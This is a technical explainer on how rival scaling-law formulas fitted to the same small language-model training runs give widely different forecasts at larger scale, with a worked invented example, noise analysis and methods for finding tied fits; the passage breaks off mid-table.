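# How rival scaling-law formulas fitted to the same training runs come to predict different results at larger scale

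## Scaling laws and the formulas that compete to describe them

A scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to small, cheap training runs and use it to predict how well a larger, more expensive run will perform. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these predictions to decide how big a model to build, how much text to train it on and whether the result would justify the cost. There are several rival formulas, which often agree closely on the small runs but predict different results at larger scale.

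### Runs, loss and compute

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that these probabilities match real text better. Training one model from start to finish is called a run, and each run is one data point for a scaling law. The inputs to a run are the model size N, which is the number of parameters, and the data D, which is the number of training tokens. The compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes, follows from N and D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual approximation, C ≈ 6 × N × D. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

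The result of a run is its loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text outside its training data. Each error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 1.7 means about 18 per cent.

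Laboratories fit formulas to small runs because they cannot afford to experiment with big ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can typically train a very large model only once, so the choice of N and D has to be right the first time. Laboratories instead train a ladder, a set of runs of increasing size that all use the same recipe (architecture, data mixture and rules for setting the training process). Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a change in the data or the training method can alter both how fast loss falls and where it stops. A formula fitted to a mixture of recipes would therefore describe none of them.

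Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One set of these runs used nine fixed compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10^21 operations. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, or nearly 200 times the largest of those budgets. Scaling laws are meant for this kind of extrapolation, but *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can cross and stay accurate. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters, and most of those that reported their number of data points fitted their law to fewer than 50.

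### Reading a log-log plot

Ladders span so many orders of magnitude that researchers plot them on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by the same factor. If loss follows the power law L = A × C^(−α), then log L = log A − α × log C, so the plot is a straight line with slope −α.

When the exponent is small, even a modest reduction in loss takes a large increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

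Most of the newer formulas add a floor, E, which is a fitted loss that no amount of scale would remove. A curve that falls towards a floor is not straight on a log-log plot, because its slope, −α × (L − E)/L, approaches zero as the loss L nears E. With α = 0.155 and E = 1.69, the values implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the slope is −0.05 where the loss is 2.5 and only about −0.02 where the loss is 1.95. Near a loss of 2.5, over a modest range of compute, the curve is very hard to tell from a pure power law with the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. This similarity causes much of the disagreement between rival formulas at larger scale.

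Subtracting the floor from every loss leaves the excess loss and makes the line straight again. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or about 88 times when α is 0.155. But the floor, E, is a fitted constant that nobody observes, and changing it would move every point on the plot. A straight line is therefore weak evidence for the value of E used to draw it.

### The forms, in the order they arrived

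A form is the type of formula a researcher chooses before fitting its constants. The table lists the main forms. L, C, N, D and accuracy are measured quantities, and the values of all other symbols come from fitting.

| Form | Formula | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A × C^(−α) | 2 |
| Offset power law | L = E + A × C^(−α) | 3 |
| Coupled form (2020) | L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD | 4 |
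| Additive form | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| Broken power law, one break | L = E + A × C^(−c0) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c1 × f) | 6 |
| Logistic curve, for accuracy | accuracy = g + (m − g) / [1 + (C0/C)^s] | 4 |
| Coupled form (2026) | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 |

Researchers have fitted power laws to neural networks since at least 1994, when Cortes and colleagues described test error as a power law of the amount of training data plus a constant. The modern literature starts with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of data, and found power laws in all four. The measured exponents were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested, and for language they were between 0.06 and 0.09.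 The team also sketched what they took to be the full curve, with a flat stretch at the start where the model can only guess, a power-law stretch in the middle, and a second flat stretch where only irreducible error remains. They had seen the last stretch only in toy problems, and nobody had reached it in a real application.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted pure power laws to the loss of language models against model size (N), dataset size (D) and compute (C) separately, and saw no departure from those trends. But a pure power law eventually approaches zero loss, which would require a model to predict every next token with certainty. This is impossible because most sentences can continue in more than one way, and they warned that their trends "must eventually level off". They estimated that compute-efficient training needs data to grow only as about C^0.26.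 Their law for data-limited models implies that loss would then fall as about C^(−0.03), whereas their law for compute has it falling as C^(−0.05). They estimated that the two predictions cross at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days (about 9 × 10^23 operations), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and a loss of about 1.7. At least one of the laws has to fail by that point. Chinchilla, two years later, came close to that much compute.

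The same paper contains the first coupled form, a single formula for model size and data in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. If D grows without limit, the data term vanishes and the loss becomes (Nc/N)^αN, a pure power law in model size. If N grows without limit, the loss levels off at (Dc/D)^αD, which only more data can lower. If both grow, the loss goes to zero, as before. The ratio αN/αD comes from an assumption about how overfitting shrinks with more data. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that this assumption had the least theoretical support of their three design principles. In a footnote, they mention a more symmetrical version with an independent outer exponent, which they passed over partly because it needed one more constant.

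In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues introduced the floor to this line of work in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained models on images, video, mathematics and mixtures of text and images, and found that an offset power law fitted the results for each kind of data. As scale grows without limit, the loss this formula predicts falls toward a constant, E, which they interpreted as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels the floor was clear, and billion-parameter models had nearly reached it. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of E, even with losses from the largest models of the day.

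Hoffmann and colleagues did put a floor under language, in March 2022, with the additive form. E stands for the error of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the further error of a model that has only N parameters, however well it trains, and B/D^β the further error from training on only D tokens. If model size alone grows without limit, the prediction stops at E + B/D^β; it reaches E only when data grows without limit too. Their fit put E at 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the unrounded constants give a model-size term of about 0.09 and a data term of about 0.14, so the floor already makes up nearly nine-tenths of the predicted loss. There is also a useful simplification. When a developer always divides the compute budget between N and D in the way the formula recommends, both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the additive form turns into an offset power law in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues'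 constants make that exponent 0.155. (Their recommended division differed sharply from the one Kaplan and colleagues had given.)

Later in 2022, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues) proposed dropping the assumption of a single exponent. It borrowed the smoothly broken power law from astrophysics, a curve made of several nearly straight segments on a log-log plot. In the version with one break, c0 is the exponent before the break, c0 + c1 is the exponent after it, d is the compute at which the change happens, and f is how gradual the change is. If the final exponent is positive, the curve falls to its floor E like an offset power law, but at the new rate. If the final exponent is negative, the loss starts to rise with scale, which the power laws without breaks cannot do. Caballero and colleagues wanted this flexibility for cases such as double descent, in which performance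 temporarily worsens as scale increases.

When C is far below d, the bracketed factor in the formula is practically equal to 1, and the broken power law coincides with an offset power law. A ladder of runs that ends well short of a break therefore contains no trace of it, so small runs cannot rule out a break at larger scale or show where it would be.

Accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, needs a differently shaped formula because it starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) sets out similar conditions for error rates: the error should equal that of random guessing when either the model or the data shrinks to nothing, it should level off as either one grows alone, and an irreducible part should remain. In 2022 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a formula that runs between a guessing level and a limit,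 and Caballero and colleagues later tested it against their own. With one of its exponents set to 1, the formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of scale. In the table's version, g is the guessing level, m is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows without limit, C0 is the compute at the halfway point and s is the steepness.

If the ladder's runs lie far above C0, the midpoint of the logistic curve, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−s), so the curve behaves like an offset power law. If they lie far below C0, accuracy is close to g + (m − g) × (C/C0)^s. A high ceiling with a distant midpoint then gives nearly the same values as a low ceiling with a near one, so the runs barely constrain where accuracy will level off.

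The most recent form in the table combines the coupling of 2020 with the floor of 2022. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the two additive terms to a power k before adding E. This is in effect the version from Kaplan and colleagues' footnote with a floor added, and Busbridge and colleagues had already used it in 2025 to study training small models on the output of larger ones. At k = 1 it is the additive form, and as both N and D grow without limit, the predicted loss falls to E.

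Videau and colleagues let k differ from 1 because, in the additive form, an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. They checked this on Farseer, a grid of 404 runs trained by another group, by estimating how the gain from data changes with model size without assuming any scaling law. The gain changed with model size everywhere on the grid, and larger models mostly gained more from extra data. Their fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on a second grid of their own. It was much nearer to 1 (0.77 to 0.90) on the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of runs trained on code, where the coupled and additive forms did about equally well. So the coupling looks real, but its strength varies with the set of runs.

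Adding k also lowers the fitted floor E on the Farseer runs, from 0.45 in the additive form to 0.03 in the coupled form. When compute is divided optimally between N and D, the compute exponent is about 0.13 in the additive fit and about 0.07 in the coupled fit. The same runs are therefore consistent with a faster fall in loss that levels off at 0.45 and a slower fall that continues almost to zero. Videau and colleagues do not believe that the true floor is zero. They explain that no run in the grid is large enough for the loss to saturate, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor and how much will decay with further scale.

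### How researchers fit a form

Whatever the form, the procedure is much the same, and it is largely the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the additive form.

To fit a formula, researchers begin with trial values for its constants. The formula then predicts a loss for each training run, and the error is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed one. Logarithms make the error proportional, so a miss of 1 per cent counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of how machine-learning performance changes with data, point out that the constants that minimise the squared error in logarithms differ from those that minimise it in the raw values.

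Next they pass each error through the Huber function, which squares errors smaller than a threshold (here 0.001) and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs have less influence on the fitted curve. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger thresholds made the formula overfit the small runs and poorly predict larger runs that were held out of the fit to test it.

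The last step is to find the constants that minimise the total error. For a pure power law, with squared errors instead of the Huber function, this is ordinary linear regression on the logarithms. That method doesn't work when the formula includes a floor. The total error can then have several low points, and a standard optimiser may stop at one that isn't the lowest, depending on where it starts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimiser from every point on a grid of initial constants, 4,500 combinations by the values they list, and kept the best result.

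Errors in the fitting procedure can go unnoticed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the additive form to them. They obtained a better fit, with a loss floor of 1.82 instead of the original 1.69. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the difference arose because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the value being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped early. With the same formula and largely the same runs, the estimated floor for all language models rose by 0.13, which is more than the whole contribution of model size to Chinchilla's predicted loss.

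Optimising properly fixes that mistake but leaves a harder problem. Theory does not yet single out any formula in the table, so the main evidence for each is its small fitting error. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the shape of their formula from theory, but the same theory pointed to exponents of about one half for idealised cases, and they measured 0.34 and 0.28. Viering and Loog reviewed decades of work on learning curves and concluded that no universal model exists.

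A formula can fit existing runs well and still forecast larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the additive form fits Hoffmann and colleagues' full set of runs well, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, add that even two sets of constants for the same form can match a ladder of runs almost equally well and extrapolate very differently.

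A laboratory can easily end up with four or five formulas whose errors on its ladder of smaller training runs are too similar to show which is best, but which give different predictions for a run 10 to 1,000 times larger. The laboratory then has to work out what it can still conclude about the loss or accuracy that run will reach, the compute needed to hit a target, and whether progress is about to level off.

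## One set of runs, four formulas, and the loss each predicts

The five models in this example are invented. Their losses come from a formula, so we can check each forecast against the correct loss at larger scale. With real models, we could do this only after training the larger one.

The five runs range from 1 to 100 units of compute, and each uses about 3.16 times (the square root of 10) as much as the one before it. Their losses follow L = 1.8 + 1.4 × C^(−0.2), where C is compute. This is an offset power law with a floor of 1.8 and no noise. The losses are 3.20, 2.91, 2.68, 2.50 and 2.36, and all the figures below are calculated from the unrounded values.

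### Four fits

A researcher who has only the five losses does not know which formula produced them and has to try different ones. The pure power law is the easiest to try, and linear regression of log L on log C gives L = 3.162 × C^(−0.0663).

The broken power law in this example has no floor, and its one break is a sharp corner at the middle run, C = 10. Fitting two straight lines that meet there gives an exponent of 0.077 below the corner and 0.055 above it.

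To fit an offset power law, the researcher also needs a floor. If the first guess is 1.5, subtracting it from every loss and regressing the logarithm of what remains gives L = 1.5 + 1.683 × C^(−0.149). A guess of 1.8 gives the original formula exactly.

| Compute | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss | 3.200 | 2.912 | 2.683 | 2.502 | 2.357 | |
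| Pure | 3.162 | 2.930 | 2.715 | 2.515 | 2.331 | 1.2% |
| Broken at 10 | 3.194 | 2.923 | 2.674 | 2.509 | 2.354 | 0.4% |
| Offset, floor 1.5 | 3.183 | 2.919 | 2.695 | 2.507 | 2.349 | 0.5% |
| Offset, floor 1.8 | 3.200 | 2.912 | 2.683 | 2.502 | 2.357 | none |

The pure law predicts too low a loss at both ends of the ladder and too high a loss in the middle, as any straight line does when fitted to points on a flattening curve. The fit with a floor of 1.5 errs in the same pattern, but by less than half as much, because its curve bends, though not enough.

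### How much noise would hide the errors

Two runs with the same recipe and size end at different losses, because each starts from different random parameters and may process its data in a different order. This run-to-run noise can hide the errors in the table. As a rough rule for so few runs, noise about as large as a formula's error will hide that error. The pure law would look acceptable only if the noise were at least around 1.2 per cent, while around 0.4 or 0.5 per cent would be enough for the broken law and the formula with a floor of 1.5.

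Seed noise in real language models is usually smaller than that. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that the standard deviation between seeds shrinks as the loss falls, and that 0.002 is a reasonable figure for losses below 3. At a loss of 2.5 this is 0.08 per cent, about a fifteenth of the pure law's largest error and about a fifth of the broken law's. Models trained on little data are noisier. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.008. That would be nearly 0.3 per cent of a loss of 3, enough to obscure the two smaller errors. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) reports differences of up to 2 per cent between machine translation runs, which would hide all of the errors in the table.

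Considering seed noise alone, a careful modern laboratory with these five losses should be able to reject the pure law, and probably the other two wrong fits as well. Real ladders are less helpful, partly because they usually have only one run at each size, as Mlodozeniec and Frei point out for the ones they studied. The researcher therefore cannot measure the noise from the ladder itself.

Tuning also affects the fitted law. Every run needs settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and a model with poor settings ends at a higher loss than it could have reached. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted additive scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of settings at each size. With 4 settings per size no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With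 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings were rarer for small models. About 8 per cent of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28 per cent at 134 million.

Unlike seed noise, bad tuning mostly raises the loss, and it affects the smallest runs most. If the loss of the smallest run in the example rises by 1 per cent, from 3.200 to 3.232, and the other four stay the same, the pure law becomes steeper and its forecast for a run of 100,000 units drops by 1.4 per cent. But the points now curve more, so the best-fitting floor of an offset law rises from 1.8 to about 1.9, which makes its forecast more pessimistic.

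### The forecasts

Here are the losses that the four fits give for runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger than the largest run on the ladder.

| Formula | 10 times (C = 1,000) | 100 times (C = 10,000) | 1,000 times (C = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.47 |
| Broken at 10 | 2.07 | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| Offset, floor 1.5 | 2.10 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Offset, floor 1.8 (true) | 2.15 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

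Within the range of the training runs, the losses predicted by the four formulas never differ by more than about 0.04. At 10 times the largest run, the gap between the lowest and highest forecast is 0.15, and at 1,000 times it is 0.47, with forecasts from 1.47 to 1.94. A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the true next token a probability of 14 per cent, while one with a loss of 1.47 gives it 23 per cent.

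The formulas disagree because each extrapolates the flattening of the loss curve differently. Between neighbouring runs, the slope on log-log axes is 0.082, then 0.071, 0.061 and 0.052 in absolute value. Fitting the pure law means treating this decline as an accident and extending the average slope, 0.066, indefinitely. That is steeper than the last measured slope, so the forecast is too optimistic from the first step beyond the largest run. In the broken law, the flattening is a real change that happened once, at C = 10, and the slope stays at 0.055 from there. In an offset law, the flattening never stops, and the floor determines how fast it continues. The five runs can't show which of these will happen next, because distinguishing a change of slope that has stopped from one that will continue requires training a larger model.

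Developers often also want to know how much compute it would take to reach a given loss. The next table gives this compute to target for three target losses, as a multiple of the smallest run's compute.

| Formula | Loss 2.1 | Loss 2.0 | Loss 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 480 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Broken at 10 | 780 | 1,900 | 4,800 |
| Offset, floor 1.5 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 16,000 |
| Offset, floor 1.8 (true) | 2,200 | 17,000 | 540,000 |
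| Highest ÷ lowest | 4.6 | 17 | 250 |

Estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.9 run from 22 to about 5,400 times that of the largest run on the ladder, a 250-fold range. Under any offset law with a floor of 1.9 or more, no finite amount of compute would be enough. The numbers here are round and invented, but large gaps also appear in other data. Mlodozeniec and Frei obtained a 75-fold gap from two nearly equal fits of the offset form alone on a synthetic ladder with 2 per cent noise, and gaps from 14-fold to 146-fold on real ladders.

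The range also depends heavily on the target loss: it is less than fivefold at 2.1 and 250-fold at 1.9. A developer could fairly tell an investor that the cost of reaching 2.1 is known to within a factor of five, but could not make a similar claim about 1.9.

### Why a small gap in loss is a large gap in compute

The cause is that the curve flattens near its floor. On log-log axes, an offset power law has a slope of −α × (L − E)/L, which shrinks in size as the loss nears E. (This is the derivative of the loss, −α × A × C^(−α−1), multiplied by C/L, with the excess loss L − E in place of A × C^(−α).) On the example's true curve, the slope without its minus sign falls from 0.088 at the first run to 0.047 at the fifth, 0.033 at 1,000 units, 0.014 at 100,000, and 0.011 where the loss reaches 1.9.

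Lowering the loss by a factor r takes r^(1/s) times as much compute, where s is the average slope over the stretch. Under the pure law, s is 0.066, so a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 per cent more compute. Near a loss of 1.9 on the true curve, the same improvement takes roughly two and a half times the compute.

This accounts for the gap between the two offset fits in the table. The curve with a floor of 1.5 reaches 1.9 at about 16,000 units, where the true curve is at 2.00, only 5.4 per cent higher. With a slope of 0.066, the true curve would reach 1.9 with 2.2 times the compute. But its slope falls from 0.020 to 0.011 on the way, averaging 0.015, so it needs about 34 times the compute (1.054^(1/0.015)). Multiplying 16,000 by 34 gives the 540,000 in the table. The forecasts differ so much because a small difference in loss is divided by a slope close to zero.

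There is also an exact expression. Solving the offset formula for C gives the compute to a target loss T:

C = [A/(T − E)]^(1/α).

The compute needed to reach a target loss T is (A/(T − E))^(1/α), where E is the loss floor. For the true curve this is (1.4/0.1)^5, or 14^5. The exponent 1/α multiplies any error in T − E by five on a logarithmic scale. If A and α stayed the same, lowering the floor from 1.8 to 1.7 would double T − E and cut the compute 32-fold.

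A and α change with the floor because the fit has to pass through the same five runs. A lower floor leaves more excess loss at every run, so the excess shrinks by a smaller proportion from the smallest run to the largest, and the fitted exponent goes down. Refitting A and α for several floors gives the following.

| Floor | Exponent | Largest error on the ladder | Loss at C = 100,000 | Compute for loss 1.9 |
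|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.5% | 1.80 | 16,000 |
| 1.7 | 0.179 | 0.2% | 1.89 | 74,000 |
| 1.8 | 0.200 | none | 1.94 | 540,000 |
| 1.9 | 0.227 | 0.3% | 2.00 | never |

A floor of 1.9 fits the ladder better than the broken law or a floor of 1.5, but it implies that the target loss can never be reached. A researcher who has ruled out the pure law still has floors above and below the true value that fit with errors of 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

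Real training runs show the same trade-off between floor and exponent. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fits both the additive and the coupled form to models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained for a European language-model project. The additive fit gives a floor of 1.42 and the coupled fit a floor of 1.03. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the fitted constants imply exponents of about 0.13 and 0.08, respectively. The reported standard error of the additive floor is 0.25, so the runs don't determine the floor precisely even within one form. Leaving out the floor also lowers the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six models from the public Pythia family, all trained on the same amount of data, and finds that dropping the constant term nearly halves the exponent and makes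 the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

The same work notes that reading the exponent from a straight line of log(L − E) requires an extremely accurate value of E, above all at the largest scales, and researchers usually don't have one until they have fitted the whole formula. In the example, the true excess loss at 100 units is 0.56, so an error of 0.1 in E changes it by less than a fifth. At 100,000 units the excess is 0.14, and the same error changes it by more than two-thirds.

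The choice of floor can also change which design is predicted to do better at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two arrangements of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. One puts the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals at a steady size, before each main block, and the other puts them after. They fitted a law to each arrangement at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. The laws predicted that the second arrangement would overtake the first, at scales beyond any tested, if each had its own floor, but that the first would stay ahead if they shared one. Both versions of the laws did about equally well at 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues preferred the first arrangement, partly because it was ahead near the data, where they trusted the laws most, and partly because it was much easier to tune.

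### More runs or a wider range

The obvious response to all this is to train more models. Whether it works depends on where the new runs go.

Each step up in compute lowers the loss by less than the step before, first by 0.288, then by 0.229, 0.182 and 0.144. Under an offset law, the ratio of each drop to the one before is constant, here 0.794. The drops still to come after C = 100 then add up to 0.557, which puts the floor at 1.8. In the fit with a floor of 1.5, the ratio is 0.843. Choosing between the two floors therefore requires telling 0.794 from 0.843, when the ratio is calculated from small differences between noisy losses.

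Suppose that seed noise of 0.002 is the only disturbance, and that the researcher somehow knows the offset form to be right. Five runs then determine the floor with a standard deviation of about 0.021. Training every size five times, 25 runs in all, brings it down to 0.009, since random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs. Five runs spread over a range from 1 to 10,000 units do better than that, at 0.006. A similar calculation for the pure law uses a textbook result that Lourie and colleagues apply to scaling laws. In a straight-line fit to K runs, an error in run j moves the forecast by

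h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

times that error. Here u_j is the logarithm of that run's compute, ū is the average over the runs, u* is the logarithm of the compute in the forecast, and S is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)². For the forecast at 100,000 units, an error of 1 per cent in the largest run of the example moves the answer by 1.8 per cent, and the same error in the middle run moves it by only 0.2 per cent. The ends of the ladder do most of the steering, so that is where a researcher should spend most effort on getting the loss right. Zhao and Ren describe the same effect as uncertainty in the exponent that grows with logarithmic distance from the runs, and a floor that is itself estimated adds more.

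However, the five runs in the wide ladder take 11,111 units of compute, while the 25 crowded runs take only 729. If noise were the only problem, repeating small runs would be a better use of compute.

Noise is only part of the problem, and repeating the runs cannot correct a wrong formula. If each of the five sizes were trained a thousand times, the pure law's forecast for the run at 100,000 units would settle ever more precisely on 1.47, while the true loss is 1.94. Repetition can help reveal the pure law's 1.2 per cent miss within the fitted range, unless tuning errors of similar size obscure it, but it cannot show whether the flattening will continue. A single run at 1,000 units is far more informative, because the pure law, the broken law and the floor of 1.5 miss its loss by 7, 4 and 2 per cent respectively, all many times larger than seed noise.

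Refitting to the wide ladder, with runs at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, also brings the forecasts closer together and closer to the true loss. At 100,000 units, the pure law now predicts 1.74 and the formula with a floor of 1.5 predicts 1.87, so the gap between the pure law and the true loss shrinks from 0.47 to 0.20. Their errors on the ladder grow to 3.9 per cent for the pure law and 2.4 per cent for the floor of 1.5, which makes both wrong formulas much easier to reject.

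Extending the ladder downwards gives the same benefit in this example because the true formula holds at every size. Runs at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 units total 111 units, less than the original five, and they raise the error of the floor-1.5 fit from 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. This works less well with real runs. The smallest models are the hardest to tune, and Lourie and colleagues dropped the shortest quarter of their training lengths because short runs fitted the law poorly and leaving them out improved the forecasts. They also conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off, and small runs are the furthest from that point.

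Videau and colleagues tried to keep the floor from affecting the other constants by changing the fitting method instead of the runs. They took pairs of runs in which one had at least as much of both model size and data and reached a lower loss, and fitted the formula to the differences in loss. The floor is the same in both runs, so it cancels. They then estimated the floor, E, as the median of the loss left over after subtracting the fitted terms. This removed most of the additive form's extrapolation error on both of their datasets, which suggests that much of the error came from a poorly determined floor distorting the other constants. The method helps less with predicting the compute needed to reach a target close to the floor, because that prediction still depends on the estimate of E. In the example, an error of 0.1 in E changes the answer from 540,000 units to 74,000, or makes the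 target unreachable.

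## Deciding which fits count as tied

No formula exactly fits real training runs at several scales, so a researcher has to decide how much error to accept. A formula that fits slightly worse than the best one may forecast something quite different, so avoiding the decision by picking the smallest error is risky. It is safer to work out how far noise could have moved the runs from the true curve, keep every fit whose error is no larger than that, and report the whole range of forecasts.

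### A tolerance set by the noise

Suppose a laboratory trains one model size several times with different random seeds and finds that the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of σ. For any candidate curve, it can take the error e on each run, measured in logarithms, divide it by σ, square the result and add up over all the runs:

S = Σ (e/σ)²

If the candidate is the true curve, its errors are only noise, so each term of S averages 1 and S averages the number of runs. If the noise also follows a bell curve, S follows the chi-squared distribution, and tables of that distribution give the limit that S exceeds only one time in twenty. This limit is 11.1 for five runs, 18.3 for ten and about 124 for a hundred. The laboratory keeps every curve whose S is below the limit, whatever its form and constants. These curves are the tied fits, and the spread is the range of their forecasts at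 a given scale.

The true curve passes this test 95 per cent of the time, so if it belongs to one of the forms tried, the spread contains the right answer at least that often. In the five-run example, with noise of 0.3 per cent, S is about 53 for the pure law, 4.5 for the broken law and 8 for the offset law with a floor of 1.5. The pure law fails the test, and the broken law ties with offset laws that have many different sets of constants, including floors up to at least 1.9.

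Choosing σ is hard because seeds are only one source of noise, and sometimes a minor one. When Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla losses from the colours of a published figure, the scale had only 256 shades, so they could determine each loss only to about 0.01. That is 0.5% of a loss of 2, and several times the usual seed noise. Setting σ too low rejects every formula, including the right one, while setting it too high makes them all count as tied. If no formula passes, either σ is too low or the right formula is not among the candidates. Repeating a few of the runs is the easiest way to find out which.

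A researcher who already trusts one form can use the likelihood-ratio test instead. It keeps every set of constants whose S exceeds the lowest S for that form by less than 7.8 if the form has three constants, or 11.1 if it has five. This gives a smaller spread because the test assumes the form is correct.

R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula accounts for, is a poor substitute for either rule. Most of that variation is the difference between small and large runs, which nearly any falling curve can fit. Videau and colleagues report R² values of 0.995 for the additive form and 0.998 for the coupled form on the Farseer runs, yet the additive form's error was about three times as large as the coupled form's when they extrapolated in model size.

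### Two offset laws for the same ten points

To test how far apart tied fits of a single form can be, Mlodozeniec and Frei drew ten points from a broken power law between 10^17 and 10^21 operations. Its exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. They added 2 per cent multiplicative random noise to each loss, then fitted the offset form twice, starting the optimiser once near the constants of the steep segment and once near those of the shallow one.

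The optimiser settled on two curves whose fitting errors differ by less than 0.12 per cent. At 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the compute of the largest training run in the fit, they imply a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss. A laboratory that ran the procedure once would have reported only one of the curves, depending on where its optimiser started.

Poor optimisation cannot explain this gap, because Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that the better curve's fitting error is within 0.02 per cent of the lowest that any offset law can achieve on these points. They also computed the range of predictions from all offset laws whose error is within 1 per cent of the minimum. At 3 × 10^23 operations, that range is 0.120 to 0.239. The 1 per cent tolerance is very strict here, because a curve at that limit misses the points by only about 0.06 percentage points more, on average,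 than the best curve does. That difference is too small to detect with ten runs and 2 per cent noise.

They call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. They designed this artificial example so that several offset laws would fit. Its losses also fall from about 9 to 0.3, much further than those of any real language model.

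### Finding every tied fit

A standard optimiser returns only one of the tied fits. Trying random constants would find some of the others but could easily miss the most extreme, which determine the spread. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead use branch and bound, which can rule out a whole region of constants at once.

The first step is to rewrite the formula. In the offset law, a higher E or A raises the predicted loss but a higher α lowers it, which makes it awkward to say what happens when all three vary together. So they measure compute from the smallest run and replace α with a constant r that moves the other way. With logarithms to base 10 (they use natural ones, which changes r but not the argument), the law becomes

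L = E + A × r^s

Here s is the number of tenfold increases in compute since the smallest run, A is the excess loss at that run, and r = 10^(−α) is the fraction of the excess that remains after each tenfold increase. In this form, raising any of the three constants either raises the predicted loss at a run or leaves it unchanged.

The second step is to set a range for each constant, which together form a box, and bound the error of every curve in that box. For example, a box could have E between 1.5 and 1.6, A between 1.6 and 1.7, and r between 0.7 and 0.9, with the error measured on three runs from the five-run example, at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. For each run, the three lowest constants give the lowest prediction in the box, and the three highest give the highest. Two calculations per run therefore bound the predictions of all the infinitely many curves in the box.

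| | Run at 1 | Run at 10 | Run at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss | 3.200 | 2.683 | 2.357 |
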